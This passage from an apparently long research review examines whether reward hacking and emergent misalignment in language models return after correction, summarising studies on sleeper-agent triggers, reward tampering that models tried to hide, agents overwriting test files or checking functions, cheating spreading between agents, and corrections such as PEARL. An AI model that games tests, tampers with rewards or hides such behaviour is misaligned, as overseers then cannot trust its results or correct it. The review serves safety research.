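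Each training step lowers g and s by the same amount, because both contribute equally to the agent's choice. Each therefore falls by 4.6, half of the total drop of 9.2, leaving g at 0 and s at −4.6. In any other setting only g applies, so the agent overwrites the file half the time. If three features of the setting each had their own adjustment, g would fall by only a quarter of the total, and the agent would overwrite the file 91% of the time in other settings.

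Varied training helps because training in any setting changes g, while each adjustment changes only with training in its own setting. After equal training in two settings, the rate in a new setting would be about 18%, and after training in ten it would be about 2%. Real networks are far more complicated, but the repaired Rescorla-Wagner rule explains renewal in animals with much the same arithmetic.

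A developer can tell the two lessons apart by giving the agent the same task twice, with one feature of the setting changed. If the agent leaves the tests alone in Python but overwrites them in Java, it learned at least partly "not here". The developer should also run both versions on a model that never learned the exploit, since some settings might make any model more likely to cheat.

Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, used matched prompts to look for hidden emergent misalignment. They trained GPT-4o on recipes, of which 20% were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest were harmless. The model gave no misaligned answers when asked how to make a quick buck, but 4.3% of its answers were misaligned when the question added "in the maritime industry". The rate was also zero when the prompt mentioned being bored on a road trip, but rose to 8.7%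 when it mentioned a fishing trip instead.

Dubiński and colleagues also tried to correct versions of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 trained on insecure code by training them further on up to 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless chat. Even after all 10,000 examples, models could look aligned on the standard questions and still give misaligned answers when the prompt contained reminders of code. When the researchers instead mixed the two kinds of data from the start, a version of GPT-4o trained on 90% insecure code gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time on the standard questions, but 25% of the time when the prompt told it to write its answer as a Python string.

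This is a reason for caution about the quick repairs of emergent misalignment described earlier. Askin and colleagues, for instance, tested their repairs on a broad set of prompts, which could miss misconduct that appears only when a prompt resembles the original training.

### Two results from 2024

In 2024, Hubinger and colleagues deliberately trained "sleeper agents", models that behaved normally until a particular trigger appeared in the prompt. According to *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), the triggered behaviour could persist through SFT, RL from human feedback, and adversarial training, which uses prompts designed to provoke the bad behaviour. Adversarial training sometimes made the models better at recognising their triggers, and therefore at hiding the behaviour. Dubiński and colleagues have since found that an ordinary mixture of good and bad data can create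 a trigger unintentionally.

Also in 2024, Denison and colleagues tested whether correcting simple exploits would prevent more serious ones. They trained models on an artificial series of tasks that were easy to game, then gave them a chance to tamper with their own reward. The models did so in 45 of 32,768 trials and tried to hide it in seven, according to *Reward Hacking and Agent Containment Failure* (2026). Neither training away the early gaming nor harmlessness training eliminated the tampering. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, count this as evidence that tampering can persist despite standard countermeasures, but they stress that the rates were low and that the finding has not been confirmed under natural conditions.

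Such rare behaviour is easy to miss. If tampering occurs at a rate of 45 in 32,768, a developer who runs 1,000 trials has about a 25% chance of seeing none. EleutherAI's more recent tests found much wider spread in GPT-OSS, but only to ordinary loopholes, not to tampering with the reward itself.

### Four ways to train a model to ignore a cue

Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, tested how far a correction carries over by varying the type of cue and its position separately. They studied a habit that language models already have. When a user writes "I believe the answer is B", the model often answers B, even if it would have answered correctly without the hint. This habit resembles the exploits planted in the five-method comparison, but the researchers didn't plant or reward it.

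Consistency training teaches a model to give the same answer with and without the cue. The researchers compared four versions:

- BCT is a form of SFT. The prompts contain the cue, and the model's own answers to the same prompts without the cue serve as the examples.
- ACT adjusts the model's internal activity on the cued prompt to match the original model's activity on the prompt without the cue.
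- AttCT does the same for attention, the mechanism by which a model draws information from earlier words.
- RMCT uses RL. It rewards answers so that the model picks the cued letter about as often with the cue as without it.

Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B were trained on 1,213 multiple-choice questions, each preceded by a suggested answer. The models were then tested on new questions with this cue and with five other types: an earlier answer planted in the conversation, a distracting fact, a distracting argument, worked examples with wrong labels, and worked examples with a square marking the answer.

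The table shows how often a wrong cue led the model to give the cued answer, on questions it answered correctly without the cue.

| Model | Training | Trained cue | Five new cue types |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | None | 49.0% | 54.6% |
| Gemma | BCT | 11.6% | 42.1% |
| Gemma | ACT | 24.1% | 47.9% |
| Gemma | AttCT | 25.7% | 48.6% |
| Gemma | RMCT | 9.1% | 28.2% |
| Llama | None | 55.5% | 42.1% |
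| Llama | BCT | 35.0% | 42.1% |
| Llama | ACT | 23.6% | 32.6% |
| Llama | AttCT | 27.4% | 34.8% |
| Llama | RMCT | 4.2% | 18.8% |

All four methods weakened the trained cue's influence, but they had less effect on the new types of cue. BCT on Llama made no difference on average. The rate fell from 75% to 58% for the planted earlier answer but rose from 51% to 74% for the distracting argument, so a correction can make a related weakness worse.

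RMCT carried over best to new cues, but on Gemma this was partly due to a bias toward answer D. The trained model chose D on 54% of questions without a cue, and a model with that bias will often choose D even when a hint points to another letter. When Gupta and colleagues adjusted for the bias, RMCT did about as well as BCT on the new cues with Gemma. It still did clearly better with Llama.

These results also depend on how the test situations differ from the training data. The earlier paper that introduced AttCT reported almost no cue following on held-out questions, but those questions used the same cue templates as its training data. A developer who tests new questions with the same cue templates could easily overestimate how well a correction holds in new situations.

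### Moving the cue

The researchers next moved the cue within the prompt. They used 400 questions and six wordings, and put each cue before the question, just before the answer options, just after them, or at the end. The table shows the percentage by which each method reduced the original model's tendency to follow wrong cues. A negative number means the trained model followed them more than the original did.

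| Model | Method | Before question (trained) | Before options | After options | End of prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | BCT | 95.1 | 88.5 | 40.3 | 18.0 |
| Gemma | ACT | 92.0 | 79.1 | 12.7 | 9.3 |
| Gemma | AttCT | 91.2 | 78.4 | 6.4 | 2.5 |
| Gemma | RMCT | 92.4 | 91.8 | 54.2 | 38.2 |
| Llama | BCT | 72.0 | 45.5 | −15.2 | −20.7 |
| Llama | ACT | 92.5 | 69.8 | 9.5 | 7.1 |
| Llama | AttCT | 92.0 | 66.5 | 7.4 | 5.4 |
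| Llama | RMCT | 97.3 | 92.3 | 74.7 | 61.5 |

The corrections usually worked well when the sentence came before the answer options and poorly when it came after them. A developer who tested ACT on Llama only in the trained position would conclude that it removed over 90% of the problem, but moving the same sentence to the end of the prompt brings nearly all of it back.

RMCT on Llama is the exception, since it still removed more than 60% at the end of the prompt. RMCT on Gemma had a similar result, but much of that again came from Gemma's preference for D. On a stricter count that allows for this preference, RMCT on Gemma removed only 18% just after the options and 10% at the end, compared with 63% and 51% on Llama.

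Cues near the end of the prompt are stronger to begin with, which alone could explain the pattern. The original Gemma followed 88% of wrong cues at the end of the prompt, compared with 49% at the start. To check this, the researchers compared only cues that the original model followed about equally often in early and late positions. ACT on Llama still removed 82% of cue following before the options and 17% after them. New wordings made little difference in most cases, so the correction extended beyond the training sentences but depended on cues appearing in the same position as in training.

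For ACT and AttCT, part of the reason is probably that these models process text from left to right. A cue at the start can affect how the model processes the question and options, which is the processing both methods train. A cue at the end comes after the model has processed the question, so most of what it learned in training cannot help.

Training BCT with cues in all four positions made the correction work in more positions, as the simple calculation predicts. At the end of the prompt, the share it removed rose from 18% to 93% on Gemma and from −21% to 55% on Llama. But on Llama, the share removed in the original training position fell from 72% to 38%. Varied positions weren't necessary on Gemma, where another version of BCT removed 85% at the end of the prompt even though every training cue came first. That version trained only on the answer and used a learning rate ten times higher.

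### Correct cues lose their influence too

A good correction would teach a model to resist wrong hints and still use correct ones. None of the four methods did this.

The researchers tested it on questions that the model answered wrongly without help, adding a cue that named either the correct answer or a different wrong one. On the questions used to test ACT, Gemma followed correct cues 66% of the time and wrong cues 58% of the time before training, compared with 9% and 4% afterwards. RMCT reduced the rate at which Llama followed correct cues from 58% to 5%, and wrong cues from 56% to 5%. Across all the methods and both models, correct cues lost about as much influence as wrong ones.

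A model can meet every one of these training objectives by ignoring the cue. Ignoring it also usually gave a better answer, because about 80% of the training cues were wrong. The researchers tried changing BCT's examples to account for whether the cue was right, but this mostly weakened the correction. They cite another approach that seems to work better, in which RL rewards correct answers and half of the cues are right.

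This result supports the suspicion that the SFT correction of GPT-OSS-20B taught the model to ignore cues. The equivalent for the date agent would be to stop opening test files. The overwriting would stop, but the agent would lose information it needs for honest repairs.

Consistency training may also be the wrong tool when a model behaves badly even without the cue. Gupta and colleagues cite work by Africa and Mani, who applied it to models that already flattered users and found that it made them worse. The method takes its targets from the model's own behaviour, so it can reinforce any faults in that behaviour.

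### The old route remains in use

Gupta and colleagues also examined a few attention heads, the separate units that carry out attention, which earlier work had found to pass the cue's influence on to the answer. In cases where a wrong cue still led a trained model to the wrong answer, they reset only these heads to the values the heads would have had without the cue. This restored the correct answer in 60–91% of cases, depending on the model and method, compared with at most 12% when they reset random heads in the same layers.

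The heads therefore still carried most of the remaining errors, much as they had in the original models. But these errors were cases where the correction had failed, mostly on cue types it had never covered. They show that the original mechanism still works, but not how the model processes the cues it now resists.

For ACT and AttCT, the change is mostly in earlier layers. Copying the attention weights from one block of these layers into the original model reproduced about half to three quarters of the correction, while copying the layers after the heads reproduced at most 8%. In Gemma, some of the heads attended about a fifth less to the trained cue when the correction worked, but their attention to it barely changed when the correction failed. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that these methods partly block the cue before it reaches the heads.

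The researchers then trained the models for 125 steps on harmless instructions unrelated to cues. Cue following rose in all of them, including the uncorrected original models. It rose by 14 points in the original Llama, from 55.5% to 69.9%, and by 15 points after RMCT, from 4.2% to 19.2%. Most of the apparent relapse therefore matched the increase that the same training caused in an uncorrected model.

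ACT's rate on Llama rose by about 20 points, but with only three training runs, the increase beyond the original model's could be chance. The comparison also depends on the scale. RMCT's rate rose by 15 points, which more than quadrupled it, and its log-odds rose nearly three times as much as the original model's. Some corrected models also rose more than the original on the new cue types. A developer who compared the corrected model only with its own earlier results would mistake a general effect of the training for relapse, but one who looked only at percentage points could miss a real loss of protection.

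These are small models answering multiple-choice questions with a single letter, so the numbers may not apply to agents that work for hours. The researchers wrote down their predictions before each experiment, and only 14 of the 27 they scored came true. They were right that correct cues would lose influence and that the heads would still account for most of Llama's errors.

### A displayed payoff as the trigger

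A visible score can also act as a cue. In *Greed Is Learned*, Che and Wu (2026) trained agents in MoneyWorld, an artificial environment that shows an agent what benefits it, much as a business agent might see an account balance or a sales target. The agents learned to chase the displayed payoff at the expense of the real task, and they also did this in kinds of work they had not trained on. When the researchers rewrote the display, the agents followed the new version. Agents that had never seen the display stayed honest.

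Che and Wu call behaviour that depends on a visible reward signal "reward-channel addiction". The term doesn't imply that the agent feels craving or withdrawal. The closest comparison is an animal that seeks a drug when a familiar cue appears.

*Why Letting an AI Watch Its Own Scoreboard* (2026), an AI-generated podcast about the paper, describes each MoneyWorld task as a workplace decision with several possible actions. According to the podcast, every action has a payoff, which training rewards, and a separate quality score, which the researchers use only for measurement. Because the summary is automated, it may contain mistakes.

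In one version, the description of each action already reveals which one pays best. Agents pursued money in this version whether the display was visible, hidden or random, and changing the display had no effect. In the other version, the best-paying kind of action changes from task to task, and only the display identifies it. The matching action pays about 14, an honest action about 4, and guessing less than 3 on average. Training in this version produced agents that depended on the display. This fits the view that a reward signal becomes a target when an agent needs to consult it to do well.

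The same dependence could override a model's safety training. The agents had trained only on harmless money tasks, and without a display they always took the safe action. When the display showed a payment for an unsafe action, they took that action instead. Che and Wu found this across several model sizes and families.

Hiding the display restored the safe behaviour but did not change the agent's weights. According to the podcast, unsafe choices returned to 100% as soon as the display came back, though the most extreme figures came from an unrealistic form of training that scored every available action, not just the one the agent chose. With more ordinary rewards, agents chased the display in about 77–83% of new tasks outside the safety tests. A developer who tested such an agent only with the display hidden could wrongly conclude that the habit had gone.

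### A teammate's accepted cheat

Other agents can also trigger reward hacking. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents, using released models with fixed weights. Vaid had not corrected these agents first, so their cheating was not a relapse, but the experiments show how much an agent's surroundings can change its exploit rate without further training.

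Vaid gave each agent a programming problem with one faulty test that no correct solution could pass. He instructed the agents not to cheat and to report any task they couldn't complete. In the main experiments, which used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, 7% of agents cheated when working alone. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of earlier submissions, which were labelled "accepted" if they passed the visible tests. Of the agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

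The label accounts for part of this effect. When a note said that an audit had reversed the acceptance, the share of agents copying the cheat fell from 96% to 68%. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents that then saw them cheated. An agent may infer from a teammate's code that cheating is allowed, but the code also shows how to pass a test that honest code always fails. Among agents working alone, seeing a working cheat with no name or label raised the number that cheated from 4 to 12 out of 60, so the method itself probably has some effect.

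The effect of one accepted cheat varied widely between models. It raised the cheating rate from 9% to 86% in GPT-4.1 and from 17% to 58% in GPT-5.6 Terra, while Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. A warning from an honest teammate helped much more when the cheat had no label. After the warning, 20% of agents cheated when there was no label, compared with 82% when the record already marked the cheat as accepted.

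Vaid also built networks of 256 agents in which each agent saw the unlabelled work of six neighbours. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. On a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents in the networks cheated, so the spread seems to depend heavily on the task.

In a separate experiment, agents that had seen an accepted cheat went on to a new problem with an empty record. When they continued in the same conversation, 70% cheated, compared with 32% of agents whose first record had also been empty. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. Starting a new conversation therefore removed most of the effect. The next agent that sees an accepted cheat could still behave the same way, because its weights are the same.

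## Does the exploit come back when the model is trained further?

Developers usually keep training a model after they correct it. Suppose the date agent has learned to leave test files alone, and three teams then train copies of it. The first team accidentally reuses the old transcripts in which the agent overwrites its tests. The second uses unrelated maths problems. The third runs more reinforcement learning with the test file still writable, so overwriting it earns full reward.

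If the cheating returns, what that shows depends on the further training. Training on the old transcripts would teach any model to cheat, so the result means little without a comparison to a model that never had the habit. Maths problems don't teach cheating, so its return after training on them would suggest that the correction was fragile. If the agent is trained with a reward that still favours overwriting, the training reinforces overwriting whenever the agent happens to try it.

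### A narrow fault and a broad one

He et al. retrained corrected models on bad examples and on unrelated data, using two model organisms. The narrow-trigger model cheats only when a prompt contains a cue. To build it, they took 2,000 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam, and added cues pointing to a wrong option in 80% of them. The example answers started with honest reasoning, mentioned the cue partway through, resumed the reasoning as if the cue had not been mentioned, and then gave the wrong option it pointed to.

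They tested each model on 200 new questions, with and without a cue. Among the questions a model answered correctly without the cue, the exploit rate is the share on which it switched to the planted answer when given the cue. Planting the exploit raised this rate from 26.1% to 70.3% in GPT-OSS-20B and from 19.8% to 71.9% in Qwen3-4B.

The broad-trigger model has emergent misalignment. After training on 6,000 examples of insecure code, GPT-OSS-20B gave misaligned answers 29.5% of the time to eight open questions unrelated to code. When a user complained of boredom, for example, it suggested taking expired medicines. No particular cue triggers this behaviour, so a developer can't write examples that target it.

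For the narrow fault, the correction data were 1,000 new questions with cues, honest reasoning and correct answers. For the broad fault, they were 500 general safety questions with answers written by Claude Opus 4.6. He et al. compared SFT, GRPO, unlearning and their own method, PEARL. Unlearning did badly on the narrow fault. It left GPT-OSS-20B with an exploit rate of 44.7%. It reduced Qwen3-4B's rate to 0.6%, but Qwen3-4B then answered fewer than 1% of the cued questions correctly.

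### Practising recovery from a half-finished cheat

Earlier work found that safety training mostly changes the first few words of an answer. A corrected model may therefore have learned to start well without learning to recover from a bad start. Suppose the date agent begins to reason about overwriting the tests on 1% of its attempts and goes through with it on 95% of those. Its exploit rate is just under 1%. If later training makes it begin that reasoning on half of its attempts, the rate rises to about 48%. After the same change, an agent that went through with it only 10% of the time would have a rate of 5%.

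Ordinary GRPO gives the model little practice at turning back. Once a correction has partly worked, nearly all of the model's sampled answers start honestly, so training rarely reaches a half-finished cheat. PEARL, short for prefix-expanded adversarial reinforcement learning, creates these situations deliberately. On the narrow fault, it works like this:

1. Sample 50 answers to each question from the faulty model and store the ones that cheat.
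2. Optionally, give the model a short round of SFT on honest answers.
3. For each question, set up three starting points. One is the question alone. The other two add the opening of a stored cheating answer, cut at a random point within its first 256 tokens (words or pieces of words).
4. Have the model write four continuations from each starting point. A right answer earns +1 and the planted answer earns −1, while other wrong answers don't count.
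5. Compare each continuation only with others from the same starting point, and skip any group whose rewards are all equal.
6. Update the model only on the words it wrote itself, so that it doesn't learn to reproduce the stored cheating.

For the date agent, a stored transcript might break off just after the agent notices that it can edit the test file. The agent then earns its reward by going back to the broken function. It matters that continuations are compared from the same point, because recovering from a bad start is harder than starting fresh. If training pooled all the continuations, a fairly good recovery could look worse than average.

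He and colleagues also tested a version called Prefix-SFT to see whether training from half-finished cheats helps without RL. It uses the same cut-off answers, adds to each a fixed sentence in which the model changes course, and trains the model to write the correct answer that follows.

### Back to the original bad examples

The table shows GPT-OSS-20B's exploit rate after each correction and after further training. The bad examples are the same ones used to plant the exploit. The unrelated examples are worked solutions, half maths and half code.

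| Correction | Right after | 500 bad examples | 2,000 bad examples | 6,000 unrelated examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 5.9% | 7.5% | 35.5% | 11.1% |
| Prefix-SFT | 8.4% | 9.5% | 35.4% | – |
| GRPO | 6.6% | 9.4% | 36.3% | 12.4% |
| PEARL | 2.0% | 5.8% | 21.8% | 4.1% |

All four corrections held up fairly well when the models were trained further on 500 bad examples, and much less well with 2,000. PEARL's exploit rate stayed lowest, partly because it started lowest. Over the 2,000 examples, the odds of cheating rose about ninefold for the SFT model and about fourteenfold for the PEARL model, so the exploit didn't grow more slowly under PEARL in relative terms. Prefix-SFT ended with about the same exploit rate as SFT, so seeing half-finished cheats didn't help without the RL.

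PEARL also sampled more answers per question during training, 12 compared with GRPO's four. When He and colleagues raised GRPO's number to eight, its exploit rate after 2,000 bad examples was "over 20%", which may be close to PEARL's 21.8%. They compared the two methods with equal numbers of samples only on the broad fault, so it isn't clear how much of PEARL's lead on the narrow fault comes from the half-finished cheats rather than the extra samples.

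On Qwen3-4B, SFT's correction lasted better than PEARL's. Both had exploit rates of about 7.5% after 500 bad examples, but SFT's was much lower after 2,000. He et al. suggest that SFT benefits from examples aimed directly at the cue. That can't be the whole explanation, because SFT used the same examples on GPT-OSS-20B, where PEARL did better. The best correction may therefore depend on the model, even when the exploit is the same.

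These results can't show whether the old exploit returned or the models learned to cheat again. To tell the difference, He and colleagues would have needed to train a model that never had the exploit on the same 2,000 bad examples, and they report no such test for the narrow fault. GPT-OSS-20B already had an exploit rate of 26.1% before the exploit was planted. After retraining, PEARL's model still cheated less than that, while SFT's model ended about nine points higher.

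The original planting doesn't show how an untouched model would respond to the retraining. The planting took three passes through the 2,000 examples in small batches, or about 188 updates to the weights. The retraining made one pass in larger batches, or about 16 updates. An untouched model might have reached 35% after those 16 updates, or barely changed.

### The broad fault and an untouched model

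For the broad fault, He and colleagues did include the untouched model. They trained it and the corrected models on 6,000 examples of insecure code, for up to three passes. The table shows the share of answers that the judge, GPT-4o-mini, rated as misaligned.

| Starting model | Before | 2,000 examples | 6,000 | 18,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched | 1.5% | 13.3% | 19.1% | 26.5% |
| Corrected with SFT | 3.8% | 7.2% | 10.5% | 14.8% |
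| Corrected with Prefix-SFT | 1.6% | 5.1% | 8.9% | 12.5% |
| Corrected with GRPO | 3.2% | 4.3% | 5.5% | 6.3% |
| Corrected with PEARL | 1.0% | 1.2% | 1.4% | 1.7% |

The untouched model, which had no history of misalignment, became misaligned fastest. Its misalignment rose by more than twice as much as the increase after SFT (from 3.8% to 14.8%), so that increase alone is not evidence of a relapse. On this measure, the corrected models showed no savings, meaning they did not relearn misalignment faster than the untouched model learned it.

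However, the corrected models, unlike the untouched model, had also been trained on 500 safety questions. That training could have protected them and hidden any tendency to relearn the misalignment faster. A fairer comparison would give the untouched model the same safety training before the insecure code. If it then became less misaligned than the corrected models did, the corrected models would have kept some effect of their earlier misalignment.

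PEARL's result is strong, and He and colleagues checked it with other judges and new questions. PEARL had used GPT-4o-mini's scores as its reward, so the model might have learned just to score well with that judge. But three other judges also rated fewer than 1.5% of its answers as misaligned at every stage. On 48 new questions, PEARL's misalignment rate was 1.6% before training on insecure code and 2.0% after 18,000 examples, while SFT's rose from 4.7% to 10.4%.

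PEARL's lead over GRPO is smaller than the table suggests. Both models in the table had a short round of SFT before RL, and GRPO did better without it. When GRPO started directly from the misaligned model, with eight samples per question, misalignment was only 3.2% after 18,000 examples. With 24 samples, as many as PEARL used, it was 1.5%, compared with 0.1% for PEARL. More sampling accounts for about half of the remaining difference. In Qwen3-8B, where the fault is weaker, plain GRPO and one version of SFT also kept misalignment at or below about 2%.

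### Two answers about unrelated training

The narrow exploit's rate roughly doubled in GPT-OSS-20B after training on 6,000 unrelated maths and code examples, whichever correction the model had received. PEARL ended lower than SFT (4.1% against 11.1%) because it started lower. The increase was small in absolute terms. GPT-OSS-20B answers about 110 of the 200 test questions correctly without a cue, so with SFT the exploit went from about seven questions to about twelve. The increase is probably real, because results varied by only a percentage point or two across three runs.

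*A Study of Post-Training for Removing Hidden Objectives* (2026), the technical report that compared five corrections, seems to contradict this. In it, further SFT on ordinary exam questions lowered the exploit rate of SFT-corrected models from 47.3% to 32.7%. The report appears on the website of Pengcheng Jiang, one of PEARL's two lead authors, so the disagreement isn't between rival groups.

The choice of model explains much of the difference between the two studies. The five-method report's averages come from Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B, while He and colleagues saw a clear rise after SFT only in GPT-OSS-20B. In Qwen3-4B, which both studies retrained, He and colleagues found that the SFT correction held, with the exploit rate going from 3.9% to 4.5%. GRPO had failed to correct that model, leaving the rate at 74.8%, and the maths and code examples alone brought it down to 5.2%. The five-method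 report also found that ordinary SFT corrected its small models where earlier corrections had failed. That report gives no figure for GPT-OSS-20B after an SFT correction and further SFT, so the two studies can't be compared on the model where the exploit increased.

The training data also differed. The exam questions in the five-method report made its further training close to a second round of correction. The same training lowered the exploit rate even in models that never had a planted exploit:

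| Cue | Never planted | After further SFT |
|---|---|---|
| Grader code | 33.0% | 27.8% |
| Metadata | 40.0% | 29.9% |
| Authority | 44.0% | 29.8% |

Training that makes any model less likely to follow cues could hide a modest return of the exploit. Long maths and code solutions have much less in common with the test, but He and colleagues don't report how training on them affects an untouched model. That training could have made even uncorrected models follow cues more often, as harmless instructions did in the cue-following experiments described earlier.

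The two exploit rates also measure different things. The five-method report counts every question on which a model gives the planted wrong answer, including questions it would get wrong without the cue. If a model gets 40% of four-option questions wrong and spreads its errors evenly, it will pick the planted answer on about 13% of questions even if it ignores the cue. If more exam practice reduces its errors to 30%, its exploit rate drops to 10% even though its response to cues hasn't changed. He et al. avoid this problem by leaving out questions that the model gets wrong without the cue.

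Exploit rates from the five-method report and the PEARL work can't be compared directly. The difference is clearest in GPT-OSS-20B, whose rate before any planting was between 88.5% and 98% in the five-method report and 26.1% in the PEARL work. The two studies measured the exploit rate differently, but they also used different questions and cues, so the measure isn't the only cause of the gap.

The results suggest that an SFT correction can survive ordinary further training in small models, especially when that training resembles the correction. The five-method report doesn't show that SFT corrections last in general, because its models were never retrained on bad examples, the condition where SFT did worst on GPT-OSS-20B.

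### Do models drift back towards their earlier training?

*Language Models Resist Alignment* (2024) proposes a general reason for corrections to fade, which is that language models are "elastic". By this it means that they tend to keep the patterns they learned in pretraining, the first and by far the largest stage of training, and to return to those patterns when later training disturbs them. It also reports that models with more alignment training returned faster to their earlier patterns when researchers then trained them in the opposite direction.

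*Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) adds that some training examples cause more drift than others, and that the worst are those that differ most from what the aligned model would have written. If so, a developer could reduce the drift by leaving such examples out of later training.

Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, worked out how such a return could arise during SFT. If s is the share of a model's answers that are good, then in the simplest case:

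change in s ∝ s(1 − s) × (drive + rebound)

rebound = (1 − s) × C(bad) − s × C(good)

The drive is the effect of the new training examples. C measures how concentrated a set of answers is. It equals 1 if the answers always use the same wording and 0.1 if they are spread evenly over ten wordings. The rebound happens because SFT can raise the probability of new words only by lowering the probability of others, and the words the model already favours have the most probability to lose.

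Suppose 95% of a model's answers are good, and its bad answers are spread over ten wordings. If every good answer is the same stock refusal, the rebound is 0.05 × 0.1 − 0.95 × 1, or about −0.95. If the good answers are also spread over ten wordings, it is only −0.09. The formula predicts that a correction built on varied examples will last longer. It also predicts a pull towards good answers when most answers are bad, so misaligned models should be unstable too.

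Huang and colleagues tested the prediction about variety with four sets of safety examples, ranging from a single refusal template to answers in many styles. The models started out equally safe, but those trained on narrower sets became unsafe faster when trained further, both on harmful examples and on Alpaca, a collection of ordinary instructions. Misaligned models also recovered within a few steps of benign training. When the researchers retrained the recovered models on bad examples, the misalignment returned quickly, and sooner in models that had originally trained on bad examples for longer.

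The researchers couldn't measure the two forces directly in models of this size, so the experiments show only that the behaviour is consistent with the formula. The experiments also cover only SFT on limited data. The models returned to their starting level quickly no matter how long the first stage of training had lasted, which doesn't fit well with the earlier claim that deeper alignment reverses faster.

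Whether a corrected exploit returns can depend on which earlier training the model drifts towards. He and colleagues planted their exploit with brief fine-tuning after a vast amount of pretraining. If the model drifts towards its pretraining, both the exploit and the correction should weaken, leaving the model close to its untouched state. Several results fit this. SFT cut GPT-OSS-20B's exploit rate far below the original 26.1%, and unrelated training moved it part of the way back up. On the broad fault, the same unrelated training lowered the SFT-corrected model's misalignment rate from 3.6% to 0.9%, slightly below the untouched model's 1.5%. In the five-method report, further SFT moved the corrected models towards the range of models that never had the exploit.

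Drift towards earlier training doesn't explain the failed GRPO correction of Qwen3-4B. That model's exploit rate fell to 5.2%, well below the untouched model's 19.8%, so the maths and code examples must have made it less responsive to cues in some other way. The cases that drift does explain are also weak evidence about an agent that has practised an exploit through a long RL run. The exploit would be a much larger part of that agent's training history, so drift towards earlier training might bring it back.

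### When the reward still pays

A rare exploit can become a model's main behaviour if training still rewards cheating. *Countdown-Code* gave models a set of numbers and asked for an arithmetic expression that reaches a target. The models could edit both the solution file and the file that checks it, so they could earn the reward by solving the problem or by tampering with the check.

OpenAI's o4-mini wrote about 16,000 example solutions and occasionally cheated when it got stuck. The researchers kept the 15,599 that passed the check, as a developer who sees only the proxy reward would. About 1.2% of these were cheats. After SFT on this mixture, the models almost never cheated at the start of RL, but several began to within 100 steps. The cheating rates of Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B peaked at 80–90% during training. In the final evaluation, Qwen2.5-7B cheated on 96.3% of problems when it always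 chose the most likely next word, and on 85.0% with random sampling.

The few cheating examples in the SFT data seem to have caused this. When the researchers removed them, cheating stayed near zero. When they ran RL without any SFT, only two of eight models learned to cheat, and Qwen2.5-7B wasn't one of them. Qwen2.5-7B's exploit also matched the examples. When it cheated, it nearly always overwrote the checking function, a trick o4-mini had used in its examples, while Qwen2.5-3B, which learned to cheat from RL alone, changed the target number.

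A cheating rate near zero is very different from zero when training samples so many answers. Each RL step used eight answers to each of 32 problems, or 256 in all. If a model cheats once in 1,000 answers, a single step has about a 23% chance of including a cheat, and 100 steps will include about 26, each of which training can reinforce if it works. If the model cheats once in a million answers, those 100 steps have only about a 2.5% chance of including any. A developer who tests a corrected agent on a few hundred tasks can't tell these two rates apart.

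Some models cheated little, with Llama-3.1-8B staying near zero throughout and Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B staying below 20%. To test whether the small models' SFT data had contained too few cheats, the researchers made new sets of exactly 2,000 examples, of which 5%, 10% or 20% were cheats. More cheats generally led to earlier cheating in RL. Llama-3.2-3B eventually reached a cheating rate of about 80% with all three sets. With 5% cheats, Qwen2.5-3B levelled off at about 19% and Qwen2.5-Coder-3B at about 40%, while both reached around 45–52% with 10% or 20% cheats.

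The share of cheats seems to matter more than their number. Llama-3.2-3B stayed below 20% after training on about 190 cheats in the large set, but reached 80% after training on only 100 cheats in a set of 2,000. The smaller set also contained far fewer honest solutions, so the model may have been worse at the real task. That would fit *From Rebound to Remedy*, where scarce rewards for honest work led both models to rewrite tests again in all five runs of each.

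Neither experiment corrected the models before RL began. In *Countdown-Code*, the low starting rate came from a shortage of bad examples, whereas a correction trains against the exploit and might protect better. A direct test would plant an exploit, correct it, and then run RL with a reward that still favours the exploit, with the same RL run on a model that never had it. He et al. didn't do this, and the RL stage in the five-method report rewarded correct answers.

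A developer who can detect tampering can lower the reward for it. *Countdown-Code* tested this on Qwen2.5-7B after its contaminated SFT, reducing the reward for cheating by 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75 during RL. Each penalty kept cheating below 20%, and the model continued to improve at the real task, even though a successful cheat still earned more than an honest failure. The benefit carried over to HumanEval, a standard coding test, where the largest penalty reduced cheating among solutions that passed the visible tests from 38% to 15%.

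A developer might instead try to protect the model in advance by keeping it close to a trusted starting version during offline training. In *Pessimism's Paradox*, Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) report that this can backfire. They trained Qwen3-14B with DPO at three settings of β, where a higher β keeps the model closer to its starting version. They then ran RL against a learned scoring system and added up how far the proxy reward exceeded accuracy on maths problems. The total was 31.1 at the lowest β, 43.0 at the middle and 145.8 at the highest.

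The evidence for this is weak. The RL stage had its own penalty for moving away from the starting model, and that penalty also grew with β, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the offline training. For most of the run the proxy reward lagged behind the true one, which is the opposite of what reward hacking would produce. Sahoo and colleagues blame a loss of variety in the high-β model's answers, but their measure of variety was almost identical at all three settings. They tested only one family of models. With only three settings, the results would also fall in rising order by chance one time in six.

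## Is the behaviour erased, or does the model still carry it?

Two corrected copies of the date agent could leave test files alone on every task, even if the correction erased the exploit in one and only suppressed it in the other. To tell them apart, a developer has to examine their internals or see how they respond to more training.

### What would show that something remains

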